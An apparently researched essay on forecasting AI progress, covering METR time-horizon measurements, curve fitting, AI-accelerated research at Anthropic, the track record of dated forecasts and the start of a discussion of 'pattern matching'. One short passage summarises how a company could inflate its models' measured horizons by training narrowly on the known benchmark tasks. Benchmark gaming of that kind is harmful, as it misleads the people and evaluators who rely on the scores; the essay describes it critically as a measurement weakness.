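| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
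| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from METR's January release. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in early March, so its current figures for the older models may differ slightly.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, after adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

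The acceleration surprised even close observers such as Cotra. In January she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given less than 20 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the models had reached the top of her range by November, although on a different set of tasks.

### When models outrun the longest tasks

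METR can locate the 50 percent point well when a model succeeds at many tasks and fails at many others, but a very good model fails at too few. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model succeeds in 36 of 40 attempts at four-hour tasks and 32 of 40 at sixteen-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50 percent at about 171 hours. With 30 successes at sixteen hours instead of 32, it crosses at 64 hours. Different results in two of the 80 attempts thus change the estimated horizon by a factor of almost three. Both estimates are also far longer than any task in the suite.

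This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, which reduced the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. In May, METR added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

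Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite, and Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. If an expert estimates 40 hours for a task that would take 20, all models that complete the task look more capable than they are.

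In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each human time as exact and leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

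The doubling time is stable because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. A percentage error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which outsiders can't check. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the measured growth would be too slow. Guesses that are too long for the longest tasks would make it too fast.

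### Why twice the horizon is not twice the intelligence

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50 percent success rate and 25 minutes for 80 percent. A user who needs 80 percent success can therefore give the model tasks less than a fifth as long. Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about half a minute. The ratio between two models' horizons also depends on the success rate. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's at 50 percent, but 1.25 times at 80 percent.

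Those two figures for GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8, which can be used to convert longer horizons into success rates. At the pace in the November update, a model released six months after its predecessor would have about three times the horizon. If its β were also 0.8, its success rate on tasks as long as the old model's horizon would rise from 50 to about 72 percent. Someone using both models for the same work would notice the improvement but would probably not call the new one three times as smart.

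Even within METR's own suite, equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people. Over most of the range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises at all. Moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten.

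Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions on held-back tasks when they allowed for the flat stretch. Doing so also moved the horizons of some older models outside METR's original confidence intervals. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their own ability scores for the models, which have no connection to hours, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore show a general score for software ability, labelled in hours. Such a score has no true zero, so the chart would be good evidence of steady progress but weaker evidence for any particular multiple.

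Long tasks also differ from short ones in kind. A four-minute task may be looking up a fact, while a task of many hours may be finding a fault in a complicated system where each repair exposes another problem. METR excludes long tasks that are only collections of short ones, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. A model that moves from four-minute tasks to eight-hour ones has therefore gained knowledge and ways of working as well as the ability to keep going for longer. Task length measures these gains together, so we can't use it to tell how large each one is. It also isn't proportional to intelligence, even among people, since someone who can work alone for a week isn't five times as intelligent as someone who needs instructions every morning.

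In some other fields, too, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak link between them: a METR study of questions about videos and a broad study of economically useful tasks. A time horizon means little in those fields, because a model may fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones.

### METR's replies

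Transformer observes that many people who share METR's graph take it to imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an eight-hour task in the suite to a day's work for a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the project well would often finish much sooner. METR also acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that models do much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

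METR answers the objection about reliability by pointing out that the 80 percent horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50 percent one, and it expects the same at higher reliability levels. It doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. This answer is a good defence of the growth rate, but the 50 percent horizon is still an unsuitable guide for a customer who can't tolerate failures.

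METR makes a similar reply about software. It found roughly exponential growth in several other fields too, but from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. So a single horizon can't describe a model, even if many of its horizons double at similar rates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers, who found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it, but there are too few tasks of this kind to show a trend.

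Evidence from inside AI companies suggests a larger gap. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons for real work at 80 percent success. Faisal reports these as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predicted.

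Naam's comparison has weaknesses. It estimates these models' horizons from Epoch AI's index instead of using METR measurements. Employees may give better models harder jobs, which would hold the success rate down even as ability rises. Some real jobs may also be impossible with the information provided, and if more than one in five were, even a perfect model would have no 80 percent horizon. These problems could account for part of a thirtyfold gap, but probably not all of it, since METR and OpenAI both report that models do worse on messier work.

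### What could produce a steady doubling

METR's curve shows how the horizon has grown, but not why. The simplest possible explanation is that error rates have fallen. If any mistake makes the whole task fail, halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon. To continue the trend, developers would then only have to reduce errors by the same proportion every few months.

If a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, should be 32 percent of its 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For GPT-5 it was 18 percent. Results from repeated attempts don't fit a constant error rate well either. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random errors at a constant rate would produce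 mixed results on nearly all of them. GPT-5 seems to have lacked something that certain tasks required.

Errors still matter on tasks that models sometimes complete and sometimes fail. If falling error rates are the main cause of the doubling, the length of task that the next generation can complete should grow by a similar factor at 50 and 80 percent success. The next generation should also improve on work that developers never trained it to do, because carrying out steps reliably helps with almost any long task.

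Training on longer tasks is a better explanation for the consistent failures. Developers can build longer tasks for reinforcement learning each year. A model that has practised repairing a single function may fail at redesigning a whole program until it has practised that too. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check, so we would expect acceleration there if training tasks were driving it. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, but it had little data from before reasoning models, which made an acceleration hard to detect.

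There is some evidence against a strong version of this idea. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that much more reinforcement learning could plausibly have brought horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Instead, the doubling time only shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, so more reinforcement learning evidently helped but didn't produce a very large jump.

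If longer training tasks are the main cause, the next model should improve most on software tasks about as long as those it practised on, and much less on work that no program can score. A model has to finish a task before it gets a score, so each attempt at a longer task takes more compute, and developers can run fewer of them. The horizon would then grow more slowly unless skills from shorter tasks carried over to longer ones.

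A company could also raise its models' horizon by training them for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only about 14 tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours, mostly security puzzles and machine-learning problems. It adds that HCAST's documentation describes these tasks, so a company would know what to train for. The enlarged suite makes this harder, but a narrow advance in security and machine learning could still produce the same rise on the chart as a broad advance in software ability.

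A third possible cause is that developers fix the most common failures first. Suppose half of a model's failures come from one fault, a quarter from a second, an eighth from a third and so on. Fixing the most common remaining fault then halves the failures. If each failure is a fatal error of the kind described above, each fix also doubles the horizon. Suppose instead that the second fault is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth. The first ten fixes then remove 94 percent of the failures, but halving what is left takes about ten more fixes, and halving it again takes about twenty more. To keep the horizon doubling at the same pace, developers would have to fix faults faster and faster, perhaps with the help of AI.

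On this account, the next generation should be much better at whatever the current model most often gets wrong, so users could make a fair guess at the improvements by studying that model's failures. Improvement would slow in later generations once there were many remaining faults and each was rare, unless developers found a single change that removed many of them at once.

The three causes can operate together, and higher spending on running the models may be a fourth. METR's David Rein discusses this spending in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The uneven progress across fields suggests that training on checkable tasks accounts for much of the recent acceleration. METR could test this by measuring the next model on two sets of equally long software tasks, one similar to the tasks companies are known to train on and one deliberately unusual.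 If the horizon triples on the first set but barely changes on the second, training on similar tasks is the main cause, while if it triples on both, something more general has improved.

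## Carrying a trend forward to the next generation

Most forecasts of the next generation fit a line to the performance of past models and extend it to a future date. This is quick because it needs no theory of why models improve, but it can't show whether the causes of that improvement will last.

### From a fitted line to a forecast

For METR's time horizon, the line is

log h = a + b × t

where h is the horizon and t is the release date. Software chooses a and b so that the line passes as close as possible to the measured horizons. Since the line is straight on a logarithmic scale, b corresponds to a fixed doubling time.

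The result depends heavily on which past models the forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR gave three doubling times for three starting dates. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Extending each trend from there gives these horizons:

| Start of the data | Doubling time | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 10 hours | 19 hours | 71 hours |
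| 2023 | 131 days | 14 hours | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 22 hours | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of about two after six months, five after a year and 22 after two years. In its November 2026 update, a year later, METR estimated the longest horizons at about a working week, close to the forecast in the middle row, although it had changed its tasks by then.

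### Why an S-curve can pass for an exponential

Few things grow exponentially forever. If growth approaches a ceiling, a common choice of curve is the logistic, used here for growth over time:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the date t₀, called the inflection point, and then begins to flatten. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, so the formula nearly equals the exponential K × e^(r × (t − t₀)).

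If the horizon doubles every four months at first, the logistic curve is 1.5 percent below the exponential two years before the inflection point and 11 percent below it one year before. At the inflection point it is 50 percent below, and a year later it is 89 percent below. METR's estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two, so nobody could detect a gap of 11 percent, and the slowdown would become visible only around the inflection point.

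It is just as hard to estimate the height of the ceiling from the early data. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours follows almost the same early path as one with a ceiling of 100 hours if its inflection point comes about 13 months later. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

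### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted the curve anyway, using METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had fitted a similar curve and put it far in the future.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that the two teams measured errors differently. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so putting GPT-4 at 10 minutes instead of 5 counts as a large error. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so the same GPT-4 error counts for 25, while a 10 percent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, counts for about 300. Their curve therefore fits the newest models closely, and the older ones have little effect on it. Its typical error is about 5 minutes,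 against 18 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, because the curves were fitted to minimise different measures of error.

The curve is at half its maximum height at its inflection point in June 2025, so its value there implies a ceiling. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. If the curve passed between those values in June, no model should ever have a horizon much longer than three to five hours.

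Their second model is more interesting because it contains an explanation:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" stands for what a model can do without training in long reasoning, and "reasoning" for what that training adds. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the two γ parameters set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several such curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially, though at a falling rate, until the last curve flattens. A long exponential record could therefore come from a series of technologies that each stopped improving, with a new one arriving in time to replace the last. In that case, the forecast depends on whether another technology is on its way, and this can't be determined from any curve.

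Newer models soon passed the simple curve's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks, with a very wide margin of error. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the low end of its margin of error was 5.3 hours.

The two-part curve did better but also seems to have been too low. Ge and colleagues expected it to stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5's 138 minutes gives a horizon of about seven hours by then. Reasoning would already be halfway up its S-curve and base ability well past halfway, so the horizon could only roughly double after that, to about 15 hours. METR measured a horizon of a working week in November, so the exponential was also too low, but by less than the two-part curve.

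The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026, so the base models evidently had more room to improve than the fit suggested. This weakens the dates Ge and colleagues gave more than it weakens their idea of stacked technologies. They offered the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and wrote that a new breakthrough would postpone it. They were right that a good exponential fit can't rule out a plateau.

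### Where progress has sped up

Other researchers have looked for an acceleration in the trend. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years of its data as over the two years before. The best-fitting break came in April 2024, when the growth rate increased by 90 percent. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent around October of that year.

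Epoch AI's table gives some reason for caution about the size of the increase. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model thirteen months later, a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.3. The record then rose to 154 by November 2025. The break in the trend comes right after a year in which the best score hardly moved, so some of the faster growth afterward may have been catching up. The pause is uncertain, though, because GPT-4's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133.

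In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a specific date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added a model and repeated the test. This is fairer than comparing how well the curves fit all the data, because a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly.

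Two separate straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't determine the growth rate.

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on such conditions in reinforcement learning. For a customer whose work is more like WeirdML than a mathematics contest, the older, slower trend may well be the better guide to the next generation.

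### One jump, worked through

Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight of its models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the line, which is about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored only 1.0 point above it, or less than a month of progress.

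A single jump like this can make almost any growth rate look reasonable. If a new trend line for Anthropic's models starts at Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. If the line starts one model later, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times as fast. The steeper rate is based on little more than two models released two months apart.

Mythos could have been a lucky outlier, a one-time step or the start of a steeper line. After a step, later models would stay about five months ahead of the earlier trend, while on a steeper line the lead would keep growing. Opus 4.7 doesn't settle which it was, because it wasn't Anthropic's strongest model, and the trend concerns the strongest ones. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to its human researchers and said that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. Such gains could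 easily produce a step without changing the slope.

Later evidence favours the steeper line. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could still be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. That explanation is hard to defend once Anthropic's internal models are added. METR, which included them, estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

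The most striking jump between model generations in early 2026 equaled about five months of ordinary progress. A forecast that simply extended Anthropic's earlier trend line would have been too low, but not by enough to justify calling the new model "several times smarter."

### What could slow the trend

Extending a fitted line tacitly assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing as it did. Electricity is an obvious constraint on that growth. Suppose a training run draws 100 megawatts, and the compute used in successive runs grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, the middle of Epoch AI's estimate for the years up to 2024. If chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, the power required still grows by a factor of 3.2 each year. It reaches one gigawatt after two years and more than ten after four, which is about New York City's peak demand.

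The largest runs may already have departed from that path. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, guessed in February that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, then a year old, though they stressed that companies reveal very little about this. Progress continued because efficiency kept improving, but the trend would slow if compute grew more slowly. With compute growing 4.5 times a year and efficiency 2.8 times, effective compute grows tenfold in about 11 months. If compute only doubles each year, that increase takes 16 months.

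Money is another limit, although AI companies' revenue has grown quickly so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the early part of 2026. Growth this fast can pay for a few more rounds of larger training runs, but it can't last. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. If it grew eightfold every year, it would reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028, roughly a third of the output of the US economy.

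A shortage of training text is easier to work around. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, ten times the compute requires 3.2 times the text. A company that now uses 15 trillion tokens would need about 470 trillion for a run a thousand times larger, probably more than the public web can supply at useful quality. Companies can repeat text, generate new text with models or train a larger network on less than the ideal amount. Each of these makes training somewhat less efficient, so a shortage of text would more likely slow the trend gradually than stop it.

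The most important limit on the recent trend may be that some gains are available only once. When companies began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, it was a tiny share of training cost. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had increased the compute for it about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. Once reinforcement learning accounts for half of that total, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Forecasters who extend the fast trend since 2024 are partly extending a period when this kind of training cost very little.

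### What could speed it up

AI systems also do some of the research that produces their successors. If their share of that research grows, progress could accelerate even with the same people and chips.

The most thorough outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where it interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. The team's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks.

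Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the AECI estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, 1.4 would be closer to the truth.

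METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, which agrees with Anthropic's account of Mythos.

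Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case rests mainly on the index, which mostly contains tasks with clear answers. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

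A large increase in researchers' productivity doesn't produce an equal increase in progress, because experiments also need compute. A simple formula for this is

speed-up of progress = u^a

where u is how many times more work the researchers get done and a is a number below one that is smaller when compute is the tighter limit. In an informal poll in spring 2026, about 130 Anthropic employees put their own u at around 4 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that, which implies an a of about 0.19. Ryan Greenblatt calculated that a u of 4 would speed up progress by 1.75 times, which implies 0.40.

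METR's assessment allows a rough check. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of that, the part due to AI is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With Greenblatt's value, researchers would have to be about 3.7 times as productive, close to what the employees reported. With Anthropic's value, they would have to be about 17 times as productive, which hardly anyone claims. So if METR is right about the pace, compute is less of a bottleneck than Anthropic thought in the spring. The estimate of u is the weakest part of this check. Kwa (2026) put it above 2 from coding agents alone, but other METR researchers disagree with his assumptions.

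### Two readings of the speed-up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose previous forecast was the earliest in the group, had given even odds of its arrival before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

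They estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent growth in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress about 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

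The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of these methods start from data about one company and the last one incorporates METR's estimate. In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November was less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, so keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means relying on a small and unusual part of the model. If the true increase in pace is 1.3 times, which METR said would not surprise it, AI's contribution is only about 1.2 times, and much of the reason for the revision disappears.

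The group's earlier updates also show how much its forecasts depend on judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The date moved partly because the measured trend was faster, and partly because Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought such a system would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does.

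The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring another 2 percent, which brings another 0.4 percent, and so on. The total levels off at 12.5 percent. To keep the process going, each improvement would have to bring another at least as large, which would require feedback five times as strong.

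Naam's reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. The last reason implies that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, whose main estimate is evidence against his view that the data show little acceleration. But METR measured a faster pace, and an explosion requires the pace to keep rising because progress itself speeds up further progress.

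The next year of scores should help distinguish these possibilities. If Anthropic's models keep gaining about 27 AECI points a year, twice the old rate, while compute grows as before, AI has given research a large but limited boost. If they gain 40 or 50 points, the feedback is probably much stronger than Naam estimates.

### How dated forecasts have done

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. That did not happen. At the end of 2025, the best model on METR's software tasks succeeded half the time on those that take a professional about five hours.

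In essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called it plausible that models could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. That forecast has a year left, and METR's findings at Anthropic make it look much more plausible than it did in 2025. He also expected two to three orders of magnitude more physical compute by the end of 2027, which now looks less likely because the largest publicly known training runs were well behind that pace in early 2026. If models can do an AI researcher's job by 2027, efficiency will have contributed more than he assumed.

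In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the leading companies were getting smaller gains than expected from larger pretraining runs. The reports were largely correct about OpenAI, as its published losses for that period later showed. AI progress as a whole had not stalled, though many readers took the reports to mean that it had. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 136 to 154 over the following year, mainly through reasoning models, and progress in pretraining picked up again in 2026.

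Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and explains why its author doubted the date. Recent results in mathematics meet that standard for one discipline. For the forecast to come true, AI would have to meet it in most of the others within a few months.

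Forecasts with numbers are easier to score. The first five rows come from Lifland and Kokotajlo, who graded their own scenario and also cite a survey of forecasters, and the last from Cotra:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey: best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
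| Survey: combined revenue of leading AI companies in 2025 | about half the actual figure | about twice the forecast |
| *AI 2027*: first AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Cotra: longest METR horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about a working week in November |

Forecasters overestimated gains on a benchmark that was already close to its maximum score and underestimated revenue, which was not near any limit. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and later data raised that to about 75 percent. These grades can also depend on which version of a forecast is used. On METR's 80 percent horizon, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace that the group's model had implied but 0.66 times the pace of the curve it published, because the published graph contained a mistake.

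The same forecaster can also err in both directions. Greenblatt thought eight-hour horizons were possible by August 2025, which was too optimistic. For 2026, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below what METR's report implies.

### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Extrapolation has worked best for prediction loss. If a company keeps its training method the same, a scaling law fitted to small runs can forecast the loss of a run with a thousand times the compute. Forecasting the loss at a given date is much less reliable, because it also requires guessing when the company will do the run and which methods it will use.

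METR's original trend illustrates how forecast errors can grow for broad measures of ability. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every 196 days predicts about 2.5 hours for November 2025. METR measured 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. For November 2026, the trend predicts about 9 hours, and METR found roughly 40, although on different tasks. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about two after nine months and more than four after 21 months. Time horizons kept rising, as predicted, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed the level forecast for November 2026 about nine months early.

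Scores on single benchmarks are harder to forecast this way, and milestones such as matching a human researcher are harder still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, so a test may be useless by the time a forecast falls due. It also notes that too few forecasts have known outcomes to show whose methods work. In a large expert survey cited in the study, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two rounds held a year apart. The study considers scaling laws and trends in compute and investment more predictive, but these all describe what goes into a model or how well it predicts text.

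The record supports a moderately wide forecast for a new model six months away. METR's three doubling times from January imply that the length of software tasks a model can complete half the time will grow by a factor of 1.9 to 4.1, and the faster end fits the 2026 results better. Similar forecasts made six months ahead have been roughly right, but they concern the length of checkable software tasks. Forecasts of how much smarter a model will be in general have no comparable record, because nobody has agreed on a measurement that could prove one wrong.

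## What "pattern matching" means and how it has been tested

A rising trend in test scores is a good guide to how models will perform on unfamiliar work only if the methods that produce the scores also work there. Critics who call language models "pattern matchers" doubt that those methods do. The phrase covers three different criticisms, and evidence against one often does not refute the others.

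### Recall, surface features and interpolation

"I really like chocolate" has 20 letters, and a model could give that answer in several ways without counting.

A model could answer a question correctly through recall, because the question and its answer were in its training text. A model that relies on recall should do well on published questions and badly on new ones of the same difficulty. It might also reproduce details it could not have worked out by reasoning, such as the exact wording of a wrong option in a multiple-choice test.

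The model could also rely on surface features, perhaps that four-word sentences about food tend to have about 20 letters. In that case, rewording the question should sometimes change the model's answer even though the correct answer is the same, and a small change that does alter the correct answer, such as a missing letter, could have no effect.

Finally, it could interpolate, or fill in the gaps between training examples. Suppose a model has practised on thousands of sentences of three to eight words and now gets even new sentences of that length right. If it has only interpolated, it will fail on a sentence of fifty words. More generally, its accuracy should fall as questions differ more from the training examples in length, in the size of their numbers or in how they combine familiar parts. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) traces the idea to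 the old machine-learning principle that similar inputs should yield similar outputs.

Interpolation is the hardest of these to test because outsiders rarely know what a company's training text contains, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a question differs from trillions of tokens of text.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models both answer everyday questions about cause and effect by matching patterns, and that this works well because everyday problems usually resemble earlier ones. Evidence that a model matches patterns therefore doesn't show that it is less capable than a person. It matters more whether the model has another method to use when the resemblance is misleading.

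### The critics' case

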